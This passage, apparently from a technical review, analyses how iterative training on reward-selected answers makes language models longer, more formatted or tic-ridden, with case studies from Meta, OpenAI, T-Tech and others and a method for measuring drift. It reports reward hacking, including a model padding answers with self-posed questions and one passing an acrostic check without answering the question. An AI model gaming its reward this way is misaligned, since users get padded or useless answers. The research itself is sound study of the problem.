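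Liu and colleagues recorded the largest increase when they ran three rounds of iterative DPO without a length penalty. Their model's average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, while GPT-4 Preview averaged 2,049. For the first round, they used answer pairs from Nectar, a public dataset ranked by GPT-4, instead of the model's own answers. A parallel run with the same first-round setup averaged about 2,058 characters after that round, so this model probably did too. If so, the two rounds on its own answers added roughly 3,500 characters.

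Selection alone is unlikely to explain growth that large. In those two rounds the model wrote two answers per prompt and the reward model marked one as preferred. Suppose the reward model had simply picked the longer answer every time, and the standard deviation of length had stayed at 40% of the average, as in the earlier example. Exact fine-tuning on the winners would then have multiplied the average length by

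$$1 + 0.4 \times 0.56 \approx 1.23$$

in each round, for a total of about 3,100 characters after both. To reach 5,600 that way, the standard deviation would have to be larger than the average itself. Much of the growth therefore probably came from the DPO loss, which can push a policy past its winners. Gui and colleagues' experiments showed the same tendency when they trained only on the difference between best and worst answers.

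Liu and colleagues describe the long answers as full of meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. In one example, a user asks why the moon is visible during the day, and the model replies with a numbered list of reasons, each with a bold label. The first reason describes a full moon as "almost as luminous as the sun", but the sun is several hundred thousand times brighter.

### Bold type and lists

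Zhang and colleagues tracked formatting through training in the same way. They began with a version of Llama-3-8B that used bold type in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. The model wrote five answers to each prompt. The reward model they had trained on artificial pairs favouring both features picked the best and the worst, and they trained the model on those two with DPO.

Two training schedules used the same 60,000 prompts. In the single pass, the starting model answered all of them and then trained on the resulting pairs. In the iterative run, the model trained on its answers to 20,000 prompts, then the updated model answered the next 20,000, for three rounds in total. The single pass raised the share of answers with bold type to 4.2% and the share with lists to 44.8%. The three rounds raised these shares to 26.9% and 55.6%.

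After its first round, the iterative model used about as much formatting as the single-pass model, although it had trained on only a third as many prompts. Tripling the number of prompts for the same starting model therefore added little drift, while training on answers from an updated model added a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy exploits the reward model's biases more efficiently when it keeps generating new answers.

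Some or all of the iterative model's extra drift may have come from updating DPO's reference model rather than from the new answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the iterative model could move the same distance again in every round, while the single-pass model had to stay near its starting point throughout. A third run that kept the original reference for all three rounds would show how much of the extra drift came from the new answers. Liu and colleagues also updated the reference each round, so the same uncertainty applies to their result.

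Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with PPO, which generates new answers throughout training instead of in three separate rounds. The PPO-trained model used bold type in 22.7% of its answers and lists in 46.9%. PPO and iterative DPO both led to bold type in several times as many answers as the single pass, but PPO led to lists in only slightly more answers than the single pass.

Ordinary training had similar effects to training with a deliberately biased reward model. Zhang and colleagues measured two public models that other developers had trained from the same starting checkpoint, using reward models with more preference data. The RLHFlow project's iterative DPO model used lists in 48.7% of answers and bold type in 41.5%, which was more bold type than in the model trained with the deliberately biased selector. OpenRLHF's PPO model used lists in 57.4% of answers but bold type in only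 7.9%. Pipelines with a common starting point can therefore produce quite different styles.

### The results in one table

The table lists the changes on AlpacaEval prompts. "About" marks an approximate figure, and a dash means the published text gives no number for that round.

| Experiment | Training method | Selector | Feature | Start | After each round | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
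| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself | Characters | 1,324 | 1,385; 1,406; 1,451; 1,487 | +12% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Iterative DPO | The model itself | Characters | 1,324 | 1,567; 1,789; 1,865; 1,882 | +42% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 70B | Iterative DPO | The model itself | Characters | 1,092 | 1,552; 2,552 | +134% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | Iterative DPO, first round on Nectar answers | Fixed reward model | Characters | 1,376 | about 2,058; –; about 5,600 | about +307% |
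| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | DPO, single pass | Fixed, deliberately biased | Bold type | 0.37% | 4.2% | +4 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | Iterative DPO | Fixed, deliberately biased | Bold type | 0.37% | about 4%; –; 26.9% | +27 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | PPO | Fixed, deliberately biased | Bold type | 0.37% | 22.7% at the end | +22 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | DPO, single pass | Fixed, deliberately biased | Lists | 27.0% | 44.8% | +18 points |
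| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | Iterative DPO | Fixed, deliberately biased | Lists | 27.0% | about 45%; –; 55.6% | +29 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | PPO | Fixed, deliberately biased | Lists | 27.0% | 46.9% at the end | +20 points |

The starting lengths matter when comparing the percentages. All three models whose length the researchers tracked began well below the roughly 2,000 characters that leading models then averaged on AlpacaEval. For this reason, Liu and colleagues did not apply the penalty in the first round of their penalised run. An increase from 1,324 to 1,882 characters brings a terse model closer to the typical length, while an increase to 5,600 takes it far beyond that.

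These experiments cover length and formatting but not expressed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues' result on confidence comes from GRPO, not from repeated fine-tuning on best-scored answers.

### Applying the DPO results to training on winners

Most of the rows in the table come from DPO, and its results are a poor guide to how far rejection-sampling fine-tuning will move a model. Wang and colleagues provide the table's only direct comparison, in which DPO moved the model four times as far in the first round and 3.4 times as far over all four rounds. They tested one model with one judge, and the ratio would change with the DPO penalty $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. Dividing Liu and colleagues' result by four would therefore not reliably predict the drift from rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

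Training a model to copy best-of-$n$ winners exactly limits how far it can drift in one round, because best-of-$n$ can make any kind of answer at most $n$ times as common. A developer can therefore estimate the drift by measuring the winners before training on them. DPO has no such limit, so the model can drift further than the preferred answers in its training pairs would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues' single-pass run may have exceeded that ceiling. With five candidates per prompt and bold type in 0.37% of answers at the start, at most about 1.9% of the winners could have contained it, yet the trained model used it in 4.2% of its answers. But 0.37% of 805 answers is only three answers, so the true starting rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, which would put the ceiling above 5%. The starting rate may also have been higher on the training prompts, which were different from the AlpacaEval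 prompts.

The direction of drift generalizes better than its size. If longer answers tend to win, both methods train the policy towards them, and both made AlpacaEval answers longer in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But which method shifts style more could reverse in other conditions. For example, heavy fine-tuning on winners chosen by a strongly biased reward model could easily shift style more than a DPO run with a high $\beta$ and a nearly neutral judge.

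### Whether the drift accelerated

In Yuan and colleagues' series, answers grew by 460 characters in the first DPO round and 1,000 in the second, but the second round also used more preference pairs (6,942, up from 3,964). If length had grown in proportion to the number of pairs, the second round would have added about 806 characters, so the extra data could account for most of the apparent acceleration. The rest might come from the judge, which also changed between rounds, or from length not growing in exact proportion to data.

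Wang and colleagues gave each round the same number of prompts, and the growth in answer length slowed sharply in their self-rewarding DPO run, from 243 characters to 222, 76 and finally 17. They found that the preferred and rejected answers became more alike as training continued, which likely caused the slowdown. The gap between the two answers' scores, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent grader, shrank by a factor of nine. They also prove that the difference between the two gradients in the DPO update has an upper bound proportional to the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so nearly identical answers provide little training signal.

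The paper's own method restores the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and much of the drift returns. The rejected answer is the starting model's worst whenever that scores lower than the current model's worst. The preferred answer can come from a temporary model trained one step ahead. Length reached 1,820 characters after one round and 2,063 after two, and the two rounds took about as much computation as four rounds of the ordinary procedure. The increase is expected if differences between the paired answers drive the drift. If the later model writes longer answers than the starting one, pairing them also builds a length difference into the training data, even when the judge's scores don't depend on length. Some of the added length probably carried useful content, because the method's length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary procedure.

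Liu and colleagues' numbers suggest that the drift accelerated, but don't prove it. The first round added about 680 characters, and at least one of the two later rounds must have added 1,750 or more. However, the first round used answers from Nectar, and they searched for the best $\beta$ separately in each round, so the strength of the restraint may also have changed. A fair test would compare the second round with the third, but the text doesn't give the answer length after the second round.

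In Zhang and colleagues' run, lists increased fastest in the first round and bold type increased fastest in a later one, much as the selection arithmetic predicts for common and rare features. Lists rose by about 18 percentage points in the first round and by only 11 more over the next two. Bold type rose by about 4 points in the first round and by 23 over the next two, so at least one later round added more than 11. If a selector always picked an answer with bold type when any of the five candidates had it, exact fine-tuning on the winners would raise the share of answers with bold type from 0.37% to 1.8%, 9% and then 37%. The measured path has the same general shape, even though the training method was DPO.

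A judge that changes with the policy could speed up the drift further. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this by comparing a judge that kept training with a copy frozen at the start. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions. The model labelled its own answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels. The first update was the same in both versions, so any later difference had to come from the judge.

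When the reversed labels lowered the judge's initial agreement with GPT-5 to 72.1%, answer quality dropped by a further 12.8 percentage points between the first and third rounds if the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points if it was frozen. At an initial agreement of 17%, quality dropped by 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. With unaltered labels, final quality was nearly the same, at 92.2% with the changing judge and 91.5% with the frozen one. A judge that trains along with the policy can therefore greatly amplify errors already in its labels.

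Zhu and colleagues scored answer quality, though, and random label reversals don't favour long or formatted answers. To show the same effect for style, someone would have to repeat the comparison with a judge biased towards length and measure length in every round. The feedback Zhu and colleagues found also can't explain the growth in the experiments by Liu and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, because the reward model stayed fixed in both.

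### Whether the longer answers were better

In Liu and colleagues' run, the raw win rate against GPT-4 Preview rose from 30.4% after a single DPO stage to 57.6% after three rounds, a gain of 27 points. The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.6% to 45.5%, a gain of 16 points, so adjusting for length removes about two-fifths of the apparent improvement. In the text, they also report a length-controlled win rate of 12% for the final model, which contradicts the 45.5% in their results table. The 12% is probably the gap between the final model's raw and length-controlled rates, which is 12.1 points in the table.

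Even the adjusted gain of 16 points is doubtful, because the policy's answers average 5,600 characters and the length adjustment therefore has few answers of ordinary length to draw on. Other tests did not show an improvement. The Arena-Hard score fell from 22.1 after the single DPO stage to 18.1 after three rounds, still above the original model's 13.0. With 500 prompts, a four-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 Preview graded out of ten, was effectively unchanged, going from 6.50 to 6.41.

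Zhang and colleagues' model raises a similar problem with formatting. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 20.7%, 28.3% and then 33.1%. The gains shrank each round, while most of the bold type appeared in the last two rounds. The length adjustment doesn't correct for bold type or lists, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, strongly favoured both in matched pairs, so some of the later gains may reflect formatting. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%, and the score on a programming test slipped from 63.4% to 62.8%. Those tests don't measure the helpfulness of chat answers, so they can't rule out a real improvement in chat.

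GPT-4 models also influenced both the selection of training answers and the final judging. Liu and colleagues' reward model was trained on Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4, and GPT-4 then judged the trained policy. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to filter the examples that taught their model to grade and to compare the finished models. If GPT-4 models score long, formatted answers higher, this bias affects both training and testing, and drift towards that style will register as improvement.

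Yuan and colleagues come closest to an independent check. Their grading examples came from human rankings, and they had people compare the models' answers to 50 prompts, with three annotators for each pair who did not know which model had written which answer. Later versions won by larger margins over the fine-tuned baseline, so the longest answers were not just padding. However, the annotators were the authors, and they could still see when one answer was more than twice as long as the other. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model's grading became more accurate over the two rounds, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But people wrote the test answers, so this result doesn't show whether the model got better at grading its own 2,500-character answers.

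## What developers have reported from production models

Meta built the Llama 2 chat models largely through repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and they are the best-known production example of this method in its plain form. Most later pipelines combine it with DPO or reinforcement learning. Developers tend to mention style when they had to correct it, and they usually describe the correction in more detail than the size of the problem.

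### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Touvron and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth version, they used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, choosing answers with the best reward model they had at the time. After that, they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned checkpoint before drawing new samples.

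Only the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on its own best-scored answers. The smaller chat models were trained on that model's best-scored answers, so they acquired its style by imitation. Their outputs therefore can't show how a small model's style drifts when it trains on its own best-scored answers. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of training the smaller models on the larger model's answers for future work.

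The third version was trained only on samples from the second. It scored well overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team noticed this by reading answers, because it had not shown up in any metric. From then on they added the top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data, and they say this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably. They give no figures for the loss or the recovery.

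Each new version started again from the base model, so it had to relearn from the new training answers anything that earlier versions had learned in tuning. If the second version's best-scored answers contained few good rhymes, the third had few examples to learn rhyming from. That would explain why adding older samples helped, although the team didn't test this explanation. Losing a skill is a different problem from gaining a habit, such as writing longer answers, and adding older samples may not work equally well against both.

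The closest thing to a record of response length is the preference data, in which the average response shown to annotators grew 63% over 14 weekly batches, from 159 tokens to 259. These figures don't measure drift, because the team deliberately moved to harder prompts and longer conversations during the same period. The growth was also uneven, and the average fell from 196 tokens in the third batch to 163 in the fifth.

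As the models improved, annotators more often found two answers about equally good, and on such pairs the reward model's ranking matched theirs only slightly more often than chance. A slight bias in the reward model towards longer answers or lists may therefore have decided more of the selections in later rounds.

The other observation is about temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Touvron and colleagues found that with 10 to 100 samples per prompt, the tuned model reached its highest rewards at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3, and they advise readjusting the temperature as training proceeds. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied in both style and quality, so a developer who raises it to find better answers may also increase the drift.

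To check whether the model was exploiting its reward model, the team scored its answers with a second reward model, trained on a range of public preference data, and saw no divergence between the two sets of scores. This check can only detect weaknesses that the two reward models don't share. If both favour long answers, both scores will rise as the answers get longer.

### Llama 3 and the emojis

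Meta used stronger selection and a more complicated recipe for Llama 3 than for its previous generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, typically with 10 to 30 candidate answers per prompt. In each round, the team collected new human preferences, trained a reward model on all the preference data so far, and kept the best-scored candidates. They fine-tuned the model on these answers, synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, then ran DPO on the latest preference pairs.

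Selection this strong could change style a lot. In the sleep example, one round of best-of-10 would add 74 tokens and one round of best-of-30 would add 98. Under the exact identity from the theory, six rounds of best-of-10 would be equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000,000. But Meta trained new reward models between rounds, mixed in other data and applied DPO after the fine-tuning, so the identity doesn't predict what happened to Llama 3.

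In the early rounds, the team found too many emojis and exclamation points in the training data, which was mostly written by models. They wrote rules to remove or edit the affected examples. The data was also overly apologetic, so they identified overused phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and adjusted the share of examples that contained them. Rebalancing suits apologies better than deletion because a model still needs to apologize when it has made a mistake.

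In later rounds, Meta also gave the model system prompts during sampling, with instructions on tone, style or formatting that could differ between kinds of task. These instructions shape the candidate answers before the reward model scores them. If an instruction keeps headings out of every candidate for the sleep question, the reward model can't select an answer with headings, even if it would score one highly. It can still select the longest candidate, so the instructions have to cover each habit the developer wants to avoid.

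Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred to improve it, and the reward model then learned to rank the edited version above the original. If an annotator deleted a row of emojis, for example, the result would be a training pair in which the better answer had none. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report how often annotators made such edits.

To filter general English examples for quality, Meta had a Llama model rate them for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and also scored them with the reward model. The two sets of scores often disagreed. Meta kept an example if it was in the top quarter of reward scores or if it got full marks from the Llama model, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test. An answer with a poor mark for tone could therefore stay in the data if its reward score was in the top quarter.

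For some programming data, Meta kept only answers with perfect marks for both correctness and code style. This stricter filter lowered benchmark results at first because it removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The team then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Filtering chat answers for style could cause the same problem if, for example, the questions that need long answers are also the difficult ones.

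Meta also added a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the desired formatting and partly to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN loss includes a fine-tuning term for much the same reason.

This doesn't establish how much Llama 3's style drifted, because Meta gives no emoji rates, response lengths by round or comparison with a model trained on uncleaned data. Meta also doesn't say whether the emojis came from the reward model's preferences, the annotators' choices or the model that wrote the first samples. Since the problem appeared in the early rounds, it may have been there from the start rather than built up through selection. The average response in the preference data was 284 tokens, up from 234 for Llama 2. Meta takes the increase as a sign of more complex tasks, but a wordier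 model would also have produced it.

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning and describes how reused outputs could have strengthened it.

The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. The 175% increase could mean a change from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers or from 4 to 11 per 100, because the text doesn't include the starting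 rate.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions to use playful language in its system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The remaining third came from users who had not chosen Nerdy.

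Staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, but the percentage only counts datasets in which the effect was positive, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

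These weren't matched pairs either. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to those. If so, the link between the word and the score came partly from the policy, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI". This matters for the remedy because a model rewarded for playfulness can replace one tic with another. OpenAI did find several related tics in the training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

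Training applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The two rates could still be very different. For example, both would have tripled if the rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI takes the parallel rise as evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

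The company describes a feedback loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model uses the word even more readily.

The last three steps resemble a round of expert iteration spread over successive models. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the reused answers by their scores, so this may not strictly have been rejection-sampling fine-tuning. But reused answers can pass on a habit even if they weren't chosen that way. If the reward has made creature words common, even a random sample of the model's outputs will contain more of them than before.

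The evidence is stronger for the beginning of the loop than for the end. The audit supports the link between the reward and the creature words, and the parallel rise supports the spread to other prompts. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", so the creature words did reach the data in step four. But OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the reused outputs. One training run could keep the Nerdy reward but remove creature words from the fine-tuning data, and another could drop the reward but keep the words. Without such runs, it's unclear whether reinforcement learning caused nearly all of the increase or the reused outputs added a great deal.

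GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, so the prompt can't have been the only cause. Its training had begun before OpenAI identified the problem, so the reward and the reused answers may both have affected it, and their effects can't be separated from this case alone.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the fixes.

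The goblins were minor in one release and obvious a few releases later, as the selection arithmetic predicts for a rare feature. Without absolute rates, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether the growth accelerated.

### A corporate model with a wordy reward model

The most detailed length measurements from a production team come from T-Tech, a company that hosts its own model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that T-Tech built for Russian-language work from Qwen3-32B, an open model. The assistant handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. The team first fine-tuned the model on answers from a much larger Qwen model, then trained three specialised copies with GRPO and merged their weights. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above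 the group's average.

They developed the length controls on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows its results on Ru-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult Russian prompts, and on a sample of the company's own requests. Scores are win rates against a baseline, and lengths are in tokens.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Ru-Arena-Hard score | Length | In-house score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.43 | 1,116 | 52.23 | 221 |
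| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.92 | 1,388 | 54.81 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.13 | 2,064 | 57.44 | 384 |
| DPO, data rebalanced towards short answers | 85.56 | 2,010 | 57.05 | 375 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 82.66 | 1,274 | 59.09 | 362 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.02 | 1,220 | 58.31 | 320 |

DPO lengthened the answers on Ru-Arena-Hard by 49%, from 1,388 tokens to 2,064. Tsymboi and colleagues say that it "nearly doubled" the length, which better describes the increase from the original model's 1,116 tokens. On the company's own requests, most of which are classification or similar tasks with short answers, the increase was 25%. A public benchmark of difficult prompts would therefore have overstated the problem for this company's users.

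Rebalancing the DPO data hardly helped. The team then tried GRPO with only the reward model's score, and the problem got worse. The model started adding extra questions to its outputs and answering them, because the reward model gave longer outputs higher scores. The ablation table doesn't include this run, and the team didn't report how long its answers became.

The solution was a penalty that compares each answer with a reference length for the same prompt. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $R$ be the reward model's score, $L(y)$ the answer's length and $L_0(x)$ the length of the larger Qwen model's answer. The published formula is

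$$R \;\mapsto\; R\,(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \operatorname{sgn}(R)\cdot\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{L(y)/L_0(x) - d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}\right)$$

with $d_{\min}=0.1$ and $d_{\max}=0.3$. Here $\operatorname{sgn}(R)$ is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, and the clip presumably limits the fraction to values between 0 and 1.

The formula can't be quite right as printed, because an answer exactly as long as the reference has a ratio of 1, far above 0.3, and would lose its entire positive reward. The text describes the two constants as bounds on a deviation in length, which suggests that the team used $L(y)/L_0(x) - 1$. An answer up to 10% longer than the reference would then have no penalty, and the penalty would reach its maximum at 30% longer.

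Suppose the reference answer to the sleep question has 300 tokens. A score of 2 stays the same at 330 tokens, but falls to 1 at 360 and to 0 at 390. A score of −2 falls to −3 at 360 tokens and to −4 at 390. The sign factor makes negative scores fall too. Without it, multiplying −2 by one half would give −1, and making a bad answer longer would raise its reward. Tsymboi and colleagues report that simpler additive penalties and milder multiplicative ones all left the model able to exploit the reward.

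A penalty of this form is the same for an answer 30% over the reference length as for one 300% over. If every answer in a group has a positive score and is more than 30% too long, they all get a reward of zero, and GRPO does not favor the shorter ones. The method therefore works best if the policy starts near the reference length. Fine-tuning on answers from the same large model should help with that, but it also ties the policy to that model's typical answer length.

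The team also raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01. At the lower weight, the reward kept rising while benchmark quality stagnated. With both controls, the model scored slightly higher than the DPO version on Ru-Arena-Hard and used 41% fewer tokens, so the extra length that DPO had added wasn't needed to score well with the judge. On the company's own requests, the stronger KL penalty shortened answers from 362 tokens to 320 and lowered the score by 0.8 points, a small drop that may be noise.

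A second comparison, on the 32-billion-parameter model, used the same GRPO recipe and changed only the reward model. One version was trained on general preference data, and the other also used preferences from inside the company. Before GRPO, answers to company requests averaged 259 tokens. They grew to 286 with the general reward model and to 362 with the company-adapted one, although the score was 2 points lower with the adapted model. On Ru-Arena-Hard, both runs averaged 1,261 tokens. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that the adapted reward model had picked up superficial stylistic preferences from the company's data. This is evidence that retraining a reward model on more relevant preferences can add a bias, and that a general test set may not show it.

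The copy that specialised in following instructions drifted the other way, and its average answer length fell sharply as its reward rose. The reward came from automatic checks, such as whether the first letters of the lines spelled a given word. One prompt included a question about how many people in a sample would have allergies and a request for an acrostic on "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only the seven letters, one per line, which passed the check but didn't answer the question. The team fixed this by lowering the reward for answers that passed the check but had a reward-model score below the larger model's average. Automatic checks avoid a learned preference for long answers, but they can lead to answers that are too short to be useful.

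### Learned scores in current pipelines

According to recent technical reports, developers still rely substantially on learned scores, mostly inside reinforcement learning. They use verifiers to score much of the mathematics, programming and instruction following, and reward models or language-model judges to score open-ended chat. Published recipes are not a representative sample of the industry, so they can't show what share of developers still fine-tune on answers that a reward model selected.

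To prepare instruction-following data, T-Tech generated eight answers per prompt, kept those that passed every check, and used a reward model to choose the best of them. The checks guarantee that the chosen answer follows the instruction, but a reward model's bias toward longer answers can still affect which valid answer is chosen.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the training answers for its reasoning model came from other models. For programming prompts, the team generated up to 16 solutions with QwQ-32B and filtered them with test cases. This is rejection sampling, but because the student model doesn't write the candidates, it picks up its teachers' habits and can't reinforce its own through the data. The later reinforcement-learning stage combines verifiers with scores from a language-model judge, so a learned preference again affects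 which answers are rewarded.

The Olmo team also built preference pairs for DPO without scoring the answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced this approach, compared it with using GPT-4o to label preferences. On AlpacaEval prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on pairs chosen by model size, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o's likely preference for length. Pairs chosen by model size can still differ in style, because a large and a small model may differ in length and formatting too. In the pairs for Olmo 3's chat model, the preferred answers were often longer. Controlling length at the DPO stage shortened the output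 and led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's reports describe models whose outputs grew longer when trained with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses answers in words before scoring them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its final answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded long traces directly. Longer reasoning may have led to better answers, or the traces may have grown because nothing in training kept them short. A length adjustment that compared answers to the same prompt reduced verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

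*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that reasoning and final answers both grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. The generative reward model was one of seven training environments, so the increase may not have come from it alone. The developers strengthened the length penalties in that environment. In the others, they stopped excluding from training the answers that ran past the length limit, so these could count against the model. Alternating between tighter and looser settings gave better accuracy than keeping the controls tight throughout. The developers also tried supervised fine-tuning on answers from several teacher models, but left that stage out because it worsened conversational quality and verbosity.

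*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) limited each answer to 12,000 tokens, which discouraged overlong outputs. Its developers credit the training stage that used this limit with reducing verbose and repetitive answers. However, performance on a test of strict instruction following declined, partly because the qualities that the learned reward model favoured could conflict with the instructions.

Outside researchers have trouble filling the gaps in these accounts. As *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) explains, a provider may update a model without changing the name developers use to access it. Published studies usually cover older generations, and users who complain about a new habit often don't record which version they used. A change in style between two dates could therefore come from a new model, a new system prompt or a different mix of users, and only the developer has the intermediate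 checkpoints needed to distinguish these causes.

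## Measuring style between rounds

A developer who saves every checkpoint can trace a new habit to the round in which it appeared, and often to a step within that round. This takes a fixed set of prompts that never enter training, and a routine like this one:

1. Before the first round, sample several answers from the original model to each of, say, 1,000 prompts. Record the temperature, system prompt and length limit, and keep them the same for every later checkpoint.
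2. In each round, have the current policy write as many candidates per prompt as the training pipeline uses. Score them with the current reward model and mark the winners.
3. Fine-tune on the usual training prompts.
4. Sample from the new checkpoint in the same way, and compare its answers with those of the previous checkpoint and those of the original model.

The answers from step 4 are also the candidates for the next round, so each checkpoint needs only one batch. The length limit should be generous, because cutting off long answers hides growth in length. Reporting results by type of request helps because opposite changes, like those that Wang and colleagues saw on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, can cancel out in an average.

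### Selection or training

The routine gives three averages per round for each feature: $c$ for all candidates, $w$ for the winners and $m$ for the model after training. The selector's push is $w - c$, and the share of it that training retained is

$$\kappa = \frac{m - c}{w - c}$$

Here are four invented results for answer length in tokens, all starting from the same candidates.

| Candidates | Winners | After training | Where to look |
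|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 349 | 325 | The selector favours length, and training kept about half of the push |
| 300 | 349 | 302 | The selector favours length, but training was too light to pass it on |
| 300 | 349 | 410 | The selector favours length, and the loss went past the winners |
| 300 | 302 | 340 | The selector is nearly neutral, so the cause is the loss or other training data |

The last case is quite possible with DPO or when developers mix in answers from another model. Replacing the reward model would probably have little effect there, and $\kappa$ is meaningless because its denominator is close to zero. If the training prompts differ much from the fixed set, the developer should calculate $w - c$ on both, since the same reward model can score longer answers higher on one kind of request and not on another.

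### What to count

Token counts are comparable between rounds only if they come from the same tokenizer. The average can hide a change in which some answers get much longer and others shorter, so the developer should also report the median and the 90th percentile. For formatting, the developer can measure both the share of answers that contain a list or bold type and the number of lists and bold passages per answer. The share stops rising once every answer has a list, but the number of lists per answer can keep growing.

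A change in the model's stated confidence can only be interpreted alongside its accuracy. The developer can add several hundred open-ended questions with known answers, ask the model to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer, and compare its average confidence with the share it gets right. If confidence and accuracy both rise from 70% to 80%, the increase in confidence is justified. If accuracy stays at 70%, the model has become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues also use the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

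A model may hedge less in ordinary answers but state the same confidence when asked for a number. Hedges therefore need to be counted too, separately for right and wrong answers, because dropping a hedge does harm mainly when the answer is wrong.

These counts cover only habits that someone thought to list, so they would have missed the OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins. To find unlisted habits, the developer can compare every word's frequency between two checkpoints. One way is to count the prompts where only the new model uses a word and the prompts where only the old model does. If the word has not become more common, the two counts should be about equal.

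Testing 20,000 words at the 5% level can produce up to 1,000 false alarms, and a strict correction requires a p-value below $0.05/20{,}000$. If a word appeared only in the old answer on 4 prompts, it would have to appear only in the new answer on at least 31 prompts to pass. A rise from 4 to 11 on the same counts, proportionally as large as the first increase in goblins, would fail even the ordinary test for a single word. The results are therefore most useful as a ranked list for a person to read, based on as many prompts as possible. Longer answers contain more of nearly every word, so the list should also show each word's frequency per thousand words.

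### How small a change 1,000 prompts can show

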